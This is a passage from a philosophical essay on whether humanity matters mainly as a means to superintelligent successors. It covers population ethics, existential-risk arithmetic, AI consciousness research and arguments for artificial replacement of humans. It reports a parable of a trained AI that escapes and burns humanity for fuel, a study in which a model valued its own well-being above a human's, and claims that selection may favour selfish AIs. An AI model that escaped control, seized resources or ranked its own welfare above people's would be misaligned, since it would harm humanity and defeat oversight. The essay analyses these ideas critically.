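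Beckstead thinks that strict views have unacceptable results. Suppose a government must choose between a future of ten billion people with excellent lives and a future of far more people whose lives are barely worth living. If nobody in either future exists yet, and the choice determines who will, a strict view gives no reason to prefer either. A moderate view, which counts possible people for less, avoids this result but hardly changes the calculation. If each possible person counted for a thousandth as much as a living person, the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives on Earth would still be worth more than a thousand times *F*.

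Another alternative, the "axiological asymmetry" that Mogensen describes in *What does the future ask of us?*, has more effect. On this view, adding a happy person makes an outcome neither better nor worse, but adding a miserable one makes it worse. Many people find this natural, since hardly anyone feels obliged to have children merely because the children would be happy, but it would be wrong to conceive a child who would know only agony. A settled galaxy would surely contain some miserable lives. If the happy lives couldn't make up for them, *V* would be negative, and humanity would have negative value as a means.

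The total view implies that, for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this well-known problem the Repugnant Conclusion. Beckstead points out that his four assumptions don't force anyone to accept it. A person could hold, for example, that a life adds value only if its well-being is above some threshold. But he concedes that every known way of avoiding the conclusion has serious problems. Philosophers therefore have no agreed theory of how to value a future population, and without one, nobody can be confident that *d* × *V* is large, or even positive.

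### Tiny chances of vast value

Suppose a government can either save a billion people for certain or fund a project with one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of securing the 10<sup>32</sup> lives among the stars. The project would secure 10<sup>12</sup> lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, so by expected value the government should choose it. But if it does, a billion people will die and the project will almost certainly achieve nothing.

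Beckstead admits that the simplest assumptions behind his argument lead to an even more extreme view, which he calls *fanaticism*. On this view, any chance of an infinitely good outcome, no matter how small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. One way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how good an outcome can be. But a civilisation already near the limit would then have to refuse almost any gamble, however large the prize, to avoid a tiny risk of losing what it had. Beckstead finds no solution and recommends that people keep using their inconsistent principles, but "tastefully".

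Fanaticism is a serious problem for a person deciding where to give money, because one donation hardly changes the probability that civilisation lasts. It is less serious for the claim that humanity as a whole is mostly instrumental. If nobody else could produce the future, *d* is the probability that humans will produce it. Beckstead's estimate of at least 1 in 10,000 for the 100-trillion-year future is small, but people act on similar chances when they insure their houses against fire. Fanaticism becomes a problem again if a defender of the stage claim relies on the largest estimates of *V* while admitting that they are almost certainly wrong.

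### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count, but disputes the estimates. Many people believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically important. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first belief undermines the second.

A simple model shows why. Suppose civilisation has the same probability *r* of ending in every century. The number of further centuries it can expect to survive is

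(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

If *r* is 20%, the expectation is four centuries. Removing all the risk from the present century, but not from later ones, would raise it to five. If *r* is 1%, it would rise from 99 to 100. The gain is only one century in both cases because the danger returns afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains a century if *r* is 1%, but only five years if it is 20%.

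The gains would be astronomical only if the risk fell sharply and stayed low. Thorstad calls the idea that this will happen soon the "time of perils" hypothesis, and argues in *High risk, low reward* that it is not well supported. Bostrom gives two reasons for something like it. Once people live in many self-sufficient colonies, no disaster on a single planet can kill them all, and a technologically mature civilisation would have fewer dangerous inventions left to make. These reasons are sensible up to a point, but a hostile superintelligence might also be able to travel between colonies.

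Even very small risks add up over long periods. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to a later paper by Thorstad, gives the example of a 0.001% risk of extinction every thousand years, which leaves about a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a billion years. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, well-known models omit factors such as cumulative risk and so exaggerate the value of reducing risk.

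Uncertainty about the risk partly answers this objection. If there is even a 1% chance that the risk will fall almost to zero and stay there, the chance of surviving for a billion years is at least about 1%, whatever happens in the other cases. Beckstead's estimate takes roughly this form. Thorstad can fairly reply that nobody has measured that 1%, and that the astronomical total depends on it.

The stage claim would need less than an astronomical total, however. At a 20% risk per century, humanity could expect four more centuries, which would contain 40 billion lives at ten billion per century. That is five times *F*, so present-day humanity would still be mostly instrumental if nobody could take humanity's place. Its role would not be cosmic, though, because it would be a means to only a few more centuries of people, as most earlier generations were.

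### Hurry or wait?

The number of possible future lives seems at first to support accelerationists. If each second of delay means 10<sup>29</sup> fewer lives, then settling the supercluster one second sooner does more good than any charity ever has.

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would waste only a small fraction of the future, whereas extinction would waste all of it. He says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ten million years is 1% of a future that lasts a billion years. By the same arithmetic, settling space ten years sooner justifies at most an extra one in 100 million chance of losing that future. No one who wants to rush AI for the sake of future lives in space has shown that the added risk is that small.

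Speed could still matter through its effect on other risks, so the case for haste would depend on whether it makes the world safer. Faster progress might, for example, bring humanity sooner to a point where nuclear war is less likely. Using modest probabilities that he made up, Beckstead calculates that moving through this century one year faster could add 100 expected years in this way. He admits that someone else might do a similar calculation and find a loss of 100 years.

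MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a future in which humanity survives could still fall far short of what is possible. Beckstead similarly objects to Bostrom's focus on existential risk, because a lasting improvement in people's values might make the whole future slightly better and might be easier to achieve than preventing a catastrophe. Both points favour care, since people in a race have little time to think about which values they are passing on.

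The best case for speed comes from the interests of people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, and so live about 1,400 years more. Suppose that launching it at once has a probability *x* of killing everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

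(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical benefits. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Waiting can make launching superintelligence safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety research reduces the remaining risk by a tenth each year. In the simplest of Bostrom's timing models, the best time to launch is a little over nine years away, when the risk would still be about 19%.

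The total view gives a very different answer to the same problem. After nine years, waiting one more year would cut the risk by almost two percentage points. If the future would last a billion years, that cut is worth nearly 20 million years of delay, and with no other dangers, people should go on waiting for about 170 years. If other dangers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation each year, the wait would fall to about 60 years. These figures assume that research continues to reduce the risk at the same rate, which it may not. Still, people who care most about the vast future should be willing to wait longer than those who care less about it.

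Bostrom adds several complications, including people's preference for benefits that come soon and their reluctance to gamble with their lives. In most of his models, the best delay is modest. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerationism, which he calls abhorrent. He has a point, since several of the models favour speeding up the technology's development. But Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the forum version of the paper, he adds that he has put off the analysis from the standpoint of all possible future people, and might never do it.

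The surgical argument does not support the stage claim, whatever its merits as policy, because the patient has the operation in order to go on living.

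## Would a superintelligence have the value that the argument needs?

Huge numbers of future minds support the stage claim only if superintelligence would be valuable for its own sake. Superintelligence is defined only by ability, so a defender has to explain why that ability, or something that comes with it, has great final value. Defenders mostly appeal to how much a superintelligence would understand, how good its life would be, or how much good it would do.

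### Intelligence, complexity and knowledge

Intelligence is the obvious candidate, since a superintelligence would have more of it than anything else does. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it mathematically. Imagine every environment that a computer could simulate, each offering a total reward of at most 1. An agent's intelligence is the sum, over all these environments, of

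2<sup>−*K*</sup> × *V*,

where *V* is the reward the agent can expect in an environment and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simple environments therefore count for more. An agent that expects 0.8 where *K* is 1 and 0.4 where *K* is 3 gets 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45 from the two together.

*V* is the same whether the agent earns its reward by curing a disease or by spreading one. Intelligence in this sense is an ability to get results, and the value of such an ability usually depends on the results. A burglar who gets better at picking locks, for example, doesn't improve the world. Free chess programs play better than any grandmaster, yet hardly anyone thinks that installing another copy makes the world better in itself. This weakens a reply that a defender could make, that people admire brilliance for its own sake, as they admire a chess champion's.

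Some technologists prefer complexity, because brains, societies and works of art are all complex, but the standard measures are highest for worthless things. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Shuffling the letters of *Middlemarch* would raise its complexity, because a program could no longer use the patterns of English to save space, and random noise scores highest. A gas that has spread out evenly has more entropy than a living thing made from the same atoms. Negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of its maximum entropy, peaks when everything is frozen at absolute zero. Anyone who valued only one of these quantities would have to prefer noise, gas or frozen matter to a world with people in it.

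A defender can reply that more of a good thing isn't always better. Salt, for example, improves soup only up to a point. This is a fair reply for someone who thinks complexity is one good thing among several. But salt is good in soup because of how it makes the soup taste. Similarly, if complexity is good only up to a point, something else must explain where that point lies, and that other thing is a better candidate for what has final value.

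One better measure is "logical depth", which the physicist Charles Bennett proposed in 1988. It is roughly how long a computer needs to produce a thing from its shortest description. Noise is shallow because its shortest description is a copy of it, and a crystal is shallow because a simple rule generates it quickly. Living things are plausibly deep, since evolution took billions of years to produce them. But the output of a long and pointless calculation is deep too. If a computer applied a scrambling rule to a string of digits for a thousand years, the result might be deeper than a symphony and still be worthless.

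Knowledge is a stronger candidate, and Lovelock relies on it when he writes of handing on the gift of knowing. Its value can't depend only on how many truths somebody knows, because a machine that had recorded the position of every grain of sand on a dead planet would know far more truths than Darwin did. A defender can reply that deep explanations are worth more than lists, which seems right. It is harder to say whether a machine without consciousness would *understand* anything in the sense that people value. A university library holds more biology than any biologist, but people value it because readers can learn from it.

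### Faggella's "potentia"

Faggella uses "potentia", a term from Spinoza, rather than the usual scientific words. In his essays it means the whole range of powers by which a living thing can keep itself going, from bodily defences to abstract thought. These powers have expanded enormously since the first cells, and Faggella expects posthuman minds to expand them much further and to discover kinds of value that people can't imagine. Shapiro is less sure what the word means and tentatively suggests "the spark of life".

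If potentia is a quantity, and more of it is always better, it has the same problem as complexity. An indestructible swarm of mindless, self-copying machines would have a great deal of power to keep itself going. Faggella's more sympathetic readers therefore take potentia to mean open-ended development rather than a quantity. In this kind of development, new forms of life keep appearing and existing individuals are respected. On this reading, people should ask what kind of process they want to shape the future, instead of choosing between humans and AI. They might ask how widely that process should spread power, or which boundaries it should never cross. One such reader wants people to reflect for a long time before deciding, and to stay open to having been wrong.

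This version is much more attractive, and it escapes the objection about limits. But it no longer supports the stage claim, because a process that respects the individuals already in it can't treat people only as a means. Without that condition, open-endedness isn't enough to provide the value the argument needs. Evolution is as open-ended as any known process, and it has produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. Faggella also wants a worthy successor to be conscious, and that requirement seems to account for most of the idea's appeal, since few people would want to hand the future to something endlessly inventive that felt nothing.

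A person could also favour a successor without any theory of this kind. Suppose that decades from now someone gets to know an AI system that seems compassionate, thoughtful and funny, and she would rather leave the world to it than to children of her own. She is judging it by the standards people apply to one another. But these qualities are good reasons for her preference only if the system really has them, and most people think compassion involves feeling something.

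### Well-being and the uninhabited society

Vox's reporter replies to Faggella that value "is always value to someone". If that is right, a superintelligence has final value only if its existence goes well for someone.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that something can be good even if nobody is conscious of it. He imagined two worlds that nobody will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. An unconscious superintelligence might have this kind of value. But Moore also held that beauty is worth very little when nobody is conscious of it, and in *Ethics* (1912) he decided that nothing is good without some consciousness. The stage claim requires superintelligence to have very great final value, which unseen beauty is unlikely to provide.

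In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns of an "uninhabited society" that has advanced technology and intricate structures but "lacks any type of being that is conscious" (quoted in *Unpicking Extinction*, an essay that surveys positions on human extinction). He compares it to a Disneyland without children. Competition could produce such a society without anyone intending it. A human mind combines many abilities with activities that earn no money, such as play and daydreaming. If software could do every mental task separately, companies might replace whole minds with collections of specialised programs, and the economy could keep growing with no one left to enjoy it.

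*Unpicking Extinction* objects that Bostrom never explains what would be bad about such a society, or for whom. It may not be bad for anyone, if the last people died peacefully and nobody else was ever going to live there. But the stage claim requires the society to be good, not just harmless, and a society that contains nobody and benefits nobody is no better in that respect than bare rock.

The founders of e/acc say we needn't worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would lack consciousness, because conscious ones would outcompete them. This would be true if consciousness did some useful job that nothing else could do as efficiently. Perhaps it does in animals, which would explain why it evolved. But engineers often do a job without copying nature's method, as when they build aeroplanes that fly without flapping their wings. The founders' claim is a guess about engineering, and e/acc's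 thermodynamic arguments don't make it any more likely.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some existing AI agents plausibly have beliefs and desires, and that on several standard theories a being is better off when it gets what it desires. They also doubt that well-being requires consciousness. Their argument deserves to be taken seriously, but it is hard to say which machines it covers. If satisfying a reward signal is enough, a machine that turns the galaxy into paperclips is very well off, and a light switch wired to "prefer" being on benefits whenever someone turns it on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would say that the switch has no real desires, since it has no beliefs and makes no plans. The paperclip machine has both, but few people think that a universe full of paperclips would be a triumph because the machine had got what it wanted.

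If superintelligence were conscious, it might matter more than a human being does. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers several grounds for this in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. If people matter more than mice because they have richer pleasures and pains, a machine with far richer ones might matter more than people. The same could hold for reasoning, or for the capacity to flourish in activities such as close friendship. These are reasons to think superintelligence could have very great final value, but people have all these features too, to some degree.

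Many of those who welcome successors accept that the successors must be conscious. On Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, Martin Rees argues that people should step aside if the machines are conscious. The philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues for replacing people with happier artificial minds, assumes that such minds can be conscious.

### The evidence on AI consciousness

A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Nobody has a test for this, because scientists disagree about what produces consciousness even in humans. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues try to assess AI systems without settling that disagreement. They take the leading scientific theories of consciousness, identify the features each one treats as important, and check whether an AI system has them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out this method, and *Identifying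 Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025) develops it.

In global workspace theory, for example, a mind contains many specialised modules that compete to put information into a shared workspace with limited capacity. The workspace broadcasts whatever gets in to all the modules, and the mind is conscious of it. Butlin, Long and colleagues therefore look for specialised modules, a limited workspace, a broadcast to all the modules, and attention that the system directs according to its current state. Their 2023 report lists 14 such indicators from several theories. A system with more of them is a better candidate for consciousness, but the report sets no threshold. It found no strong candidates among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one.

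The method assumes that running the right computations is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects this in *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026). Seth thinks people expect intelligent machines to be conscious because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans. He thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, which means having a body that must constantly regulate itself to survive. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and Seth thinks a simulated brain might likewise feel nothing. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so the comparison works only if consciousness isn't itself a form of computation.

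The philosopher Tom McClelland doubts that anyone can find out whether an AI is conscious. In *Agnosticism about Artificial Consciousness* (2025), he argues that the science of consciousness rests on evidence from living creatures, which can't show whether a machine organised in the same way would be conscious too.

Asking AI systems whether they have an inner life is not much help, because they learned to talk about it from people who have one. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, partly avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey planted a pattern representing a concept in a model's internal activity, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, the company's best model in the test, detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that a model can report on its own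 internal states, but a car's dashboard reports on the engine without experiencing anything, and Lindsey doesn't claim the result shows experience.

AI companies disagree publicly about whether current systems might be conscious. Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025, and says it is deeply uncertain whether they have moral status. Kyle Fish, who works on that programme, told the *New York Times* that month that there was perhaps a 15% chance that Claude or another current system was conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in August 2025 that there was "zero evidence" of this. He worries that people will fall in love with systems that merely seem conscious and campaign for their rights, so he wants companies to avoid building such systems.

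Suleyman goes too far if he means that nothing counts as evidence either way, since the indicators are evidence on some respectable theories. But a figure like 15% is one informed person's hunch, and nobody can check it. Neither view settles what a future superintelligence would be like, because its design could be very different from today's AI. If the indicator method is sound, engineers may be able to choose whether to include the features that matter. A company that followed Suleyman's advice would try to leave them out, and the resulting superintelligence might be extremely useful to people but have no value for its own sake.

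### Would greater intelligence bring better aims?

A superintelligence might also be valuable because of what it did, such as creating billions of happy lives, but it could instead fill the galaxy with something worthless. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could therefore use brilliant planning to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis has exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal. The thesis also doesn't establish which goals are likely.

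A moral realist believes that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Realists can argue as follows.

1. There are moral truths.
2. A mind far more intelligent than ours would discover them.
3. A mind that discovered them would act on them.

So a superintelligence would have good aims.

Many philosophers accept the first step, and the second is reasonable if people discover moral truths by reasoning, because a superintelligence would reason better. The third is much harder to defend. Plenty of people are convinced that they ought to give more to charity but don't give more. A realist could say that these people are not fully rational. Bostrom answers that even if every fully rational being would be moved by moral truth, a system could be superb at prediction and planning without being fully rational in this sense.

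Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that the orthogonality thesis relies on a narrow idea of intelligence, whereas the prediction that AI will surpass humans in everything relies on a broad one. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine that outdid people in every respect could too. The objection has some force, because Bostrom's own 1998 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom", and a wise being probably wouldn't spend eternity counting sand.

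But if superintelligence has to be wise, as the broad definition requires, it is less certain that humanity will produce it, because a company could build a machine that planned better than any general and invented better than any engineer without being wise. On the narrow definition, humanity is more likely to produce superintelligence but has less reason to expect it to be good. Defenders of the stage claim have to use the same definition when they argue that superintelligence is coming and when they argue that it will be worth having.

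Existing systems offer a little evidence. If intelligence led to moral truth, different models should agree more as they became more capable. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that more capable models had more consistent and more similar preferences. But those preferences were not obviously better. GPT-4o, for example, valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Models also learn from much the same text, which would make them agree even if there were no moral truth to find.

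If the realist is right, and a superintelligence would find the moral truth and act on it, it might discover that human beings have great final value and ought to be looked after. So someone who trusts a superintelligence to work out what matters can't consistently assume in advance that people don't matter.

People might still fear that an AI pursuing the good would create a world they found alien. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, replies that human values will change enormously over long periods anyway, and that on many philosophical views the good is what people would want after ideal reflection. It also suggests a deal in which present-day values govern the region of space around the Earth and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Such a deal would let humanity and superintelligence continue together.

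### Welcoming any successor

Some people would accept almost any intelligent successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), answer them in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They quote Sutton asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everybody, since humans succeeded earlier species.

Yudkowsky and Soares care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have nothing like human values, and they want people to build superintelligence one day. Their objection, which doesn't rely on a preference for humans, is that most possible minds would not care about other minds in this way. A superintelligence built in a hurry might well not be conscious, and even if it were, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of other flourishing minds. It would want resources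 for its own goals, and would take them from everyone else. People who want a diverse and surprising future therefore have a reason not to give absolute power to something that would make the future uniform.

Soares illustrates this with a parable. An engineer says he isn't worried because he values complexity and things that achieve complex goals. The AI he is training then escapes and burns humanity for fuel, along with the children of young alien civilisations around other stars. It uses the matter to stage puppet shows across many galaxies, because they satisfy drives it picked up in training. The AI has no feelings and has long since taken itself apart, so the shows have no audience. But no two puppets say quite the same thing, so the result is extremely complex.

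The parable is effective against anyone who values complexity alone, but it doesn't show that such an outcome is *likely*. That depends on how well developers can control what a system comes to want. A commenter on *Unpicking Extinction* suggests that an AI whose basic goals included curiosity and a love of varied experience would probably care about other minds. Another replies that these goals are as narrow as making paperclips, and developers would still have to instil them. A curious AI might also be interested in people, as a collector is in butterflies, without caring about their welfare.

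Competition could make good aims even rarer. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks that something like natural selection among AI systems may favour selfish ones, which would lack the family ties and moral customs that restrain people. *Unpicking Extinction* adds that if these systems then fought one another, they might waste resources indefinitely, in which case e/acc's programme would fail even by its own standard.

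Yudkowsky has said that, to give a real answer, Verdon would have to predict that AIs built in almost any way will care about other conscious minds for their own sake, enjoy being conscious themselves, and forbid slavery wherever they rule. Verdon would also have to be willing to change course if that prediction turned out to be false. It is reasonable to ask this of anyone who would welcome whatever comes next.

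### When would humanity be a means to something good?

The table compares each case with a history in which nobody builds superintelligence, and counts only the difference that superintelligence makes.

| Is the superintelligence conscious? | What does it do? | Humanity's value as a means to it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and its life goes well | Helps other minds to flourish, or at least leaves them alone | Positive |
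| Yes, and its life goes well | Destroys other minds | Positive or negative, depending on whether its own well-being outweighs the loss |
| Yes, but it suffers | Helps nobody | Negative |
| No | Serves people or other conscious beings | Positive, but superintelligence is then a means too |
| No | Runs an empty world after people have died out for other reasons | Zero, or close to it |
| No | Destroys other minds | Negative |

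Only the top two rows describe a superintelligence that could itself be the valuable end, as the stage claim requires. The fourth row describes what most AI companies say they are trying to build.

Nobody knows which row will turn out to be true, so the expected value of superintelligence is an average over all of them, weighted by probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, a 20% chance of a flourishing superintelligence worth 1,000 units, a 50% chance of an empty world worth nothing, and a 30% chance of a destructive superintelligence worth −500. The average is 200 − 150 = 50. If more careful work raised the chance of the good outcome to 40% and cut the chance of the destructive one to 10%, the average would be 400 − 50 = 350, seven times as much. Even someone who valued humanity only for what it produces would then have a strong reason to want people to take their time.

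## Should humans make way for successors with better lives?

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that if people could build conscious machines whose lives would go far better than human lives, humanity should arrange its own extinction so that the machines can have the Earth's resources. Shiller states his premises, while writers who talk of torches and boot loaders tend to leave theirs unstated.

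### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. Such creatures could fall in love, feel joy and write novels full of self-doubt. Shiller also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, whether or not they were happy, so they age, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly. Artificial creatures could be wise, kind, good-humoured and permanently healthy. This second assumption looks optimistic so far, because developers train AI systems instead of choosing their traits one by one, and the systems pick up preferences that nobody intended.

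The moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle, under which people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller derives it from the widely accepted duty not to benefit ourselves a little by harming future generations a lot. Heavy pollution, for example, affects who has children with whom and when, so many of the people who later suffer from the damaged climate would never have existed without the pollution. It has not made them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. The duty must then be to avoid choosing a future with less well-being when a better one is available, which is hard to distinguish from a duty to choose the future with more.

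He adds that almost every policy with long-lasting effects will help some future people and harm others. If only the harms counted, people could hardly do anything that affected the distant future, however good it was overall.

This is persuasive about future human generations, but applying it to machines takes a further step. Shiller relies on the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, Shiller thinks it doesn't matter that the child is made of silicon. But Savulescu's principle covers only a couple's own possible children, so it doesn't require them to stay childless so that a happier couple next door can have another baby. Shiller therefore needs the substantial premise that artificial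 creatures count as humanity's children.

Shiller's conclusion, the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" once they can design replacements that have much better lives and use resources more efficiently. In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, since wild animals live such desperate lives.

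The thesis is milder in practice than it sounds. Each generation could be smaller than the last, so nobody would have to commit suicide, and Shiller doesn't want anyone to force extinction on people who object. If every couple had one child, eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. People might have a right to keep having children. Shiller says only that replacing ourselves would be good and decent, and leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

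### Three objections

Human imperfections might make life better, because achievements mean more when they are difficult. Shiller replies that engineers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, including mortality and bad luck in love. Humans are very unlikely to have the ideal amount of misery already. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that they will appreciate being out of debt later.

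People might also improve themselves instead of dying out. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, because nobody designed human bodies to be easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. This reply depends on resources being scarce, so it would be much weaker if machines could live around other stars.

Finally, humans add to the world's variety, as pandas and whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, and that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. He also allows that people could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. That is a large concession, because a species with a few thriving communities isn't extinct. If such communities would use almost none of the machines' resources, the argument supports a much smaller human population, not extinction.

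Shiller invites sceptics to treat the argument as a reductio and reject a premise because the conclusion is unacceptable. They could deny that anyone can create artificial minds, or that anyone could know they had succeeded. This is reasonable, but the objection could fail if the science changes. They could hold that something about humans is irreplaceable, though Shiller finds no good candidate. Or they could deny that people owe much to future generations, though he thinks few will want to.

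### Does the argument make humans a mere means?

Shiller compares human and artificial lives on the same scale of well-being and argues that the artificial ones would score higher, which does not make humans merely instrumental. If human lives had no final value, the benefits to the machines would not need to be large, and it would not matter how much the change harmed people.

What people produce is also irrelevant to the comparison. If aliens delivered the happy machines ready-made, humanity would have contributed nothing to their existence, but Shiller's reasons for making way for them would be the same.

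The argument relies instead on replaceability, which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is easy to accept: nothing is lost overall if one possible child is born rather than another who would have been equally happy. The strong form, that a new life makes up for a death, is much harder to accept. When a family loses a daughter, the birth of a baby in the next street doesn't make up for it. Shiller needs only the weak form, because nobody dies early under his plan. Anyone who would let machines kill people on the grounds that the machines would be happier needs the strong form.

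Critics of the total view often complain that it treats people as containers for well-being. This is a serious complaint, but being a container is different from being a means to someone else's good. A person enjoys her own happiness, unlike a wine bottle, which is useful because other people enjoy the wine.

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, shows that replacement is a problem for the average view and prioritarianism as well as the total view. Suppose the resources for one happy human could support ten artificial beings, each with 100 times as much well-being. If the human's well-being is 1, each swap raises the total from 1 to 1,000. It raises the average too. Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of everyone's well-being, but the value still rises from 1 to 10 × √100 = 100. On all three views, each swap makes the world better,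 until no humans are left.

A strict person-affecting view avoids this, since nobody is better off for having replaced someone else. But Hong points out that its supporters then have to say that almost any two worlds with different people can't be compared.

Hong proposes counting the welfare of groups as well as individuals. Suppose a nature reserve would give 100 polar bears five units of well-being each a year, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people one unit each and wipe out the bears. The mall produces twice as much well-being, yet many people would save the bears. If groups matter, a world of humans and machines can be better than a world of machines alone. But the proposal needs a principled list of groups. Humanity is an obvious candidate, but so are families, nations and perhaps different models of AI, and the choice of groups could change the answer.

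### Super-beneficiaries and the utility monster

In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to their view. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers might one day build something like it, which they call a "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

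They describe nine ways in which digital minds could outdo people. Some are fairly mundane. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also run thousands of times faster than brains, fitting centuries of experience into a few weeks.

Other routes to superhuman welfare involve changing what a mind can feel or want. Natural selection would have favoured making pain more intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human pains. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could also build minds with very modest desires, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist, though that example could equally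 be taken as an objection to this theory of well-being.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate minds that each benefit enormously with large numbers of minds. A super-beneficiary is an individual who gains more than any human could, but one of their nine routes to creating super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could be very numerous. A million copies of an ordinary mind are not a utility monster. The distinction makes no difference on the total view, but it matters to anyone who thinks individuals' claims should be compared one at a time, because each copy would have no stronger claim than a human being.

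According to Shulman and Bostrom, a simple utilitarian would hand every resource to existing super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". In one respect, this comes close to the stage claim. If a machine could get 1,000 times as much well-being from a person's food and energy, the final value of that person's life would never justify giving them to her instead. She would survive only if she did enough for the machines. A strict utilitarian would therefore treat her *as if* she had only instrumental value, even though, under utilitarianism, her life is good in itself. The difference would matter if there were resources that the machines couldn't use, because the utilitarian would then have every reason to keep her alive.

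A government might pay everyone an equal basic income and count digital minds as citizens. If those minds copied themselves quickly, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live, and the copies would outvote everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that limits on copying could be fair. Governments would also restrict human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

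### What it would cost to keep humanity

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to machine super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything themselves, because advanced technology would create so much wealth.

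The table applies this to Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster has 10<sup>13</sup> stars and room for 10<sup>38</sup> simulated minds, or 10<sup>25</sup> per star. It counts every mind equally and leaves out the people living around the reserved stars.

| Stars reserved for humans | Simulated minds given up | Share of the maximum that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| The Sun | 10<sup>25</sup> | All but 1 part in 10<sup>13</sup> |
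| A billion (the 0.01% compromise) | 10<sup>34</sup> | 99.99% |
| The Milky Way, at about 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> | 99% |
| All of them | 10<sup>38</sup> | None |

A billion stars is one for every eight people alive today. But 10<sup>34</sup> minds is still an enormous number, and someone who was certain of the total view and sure of getting her way would refuse to give them up.

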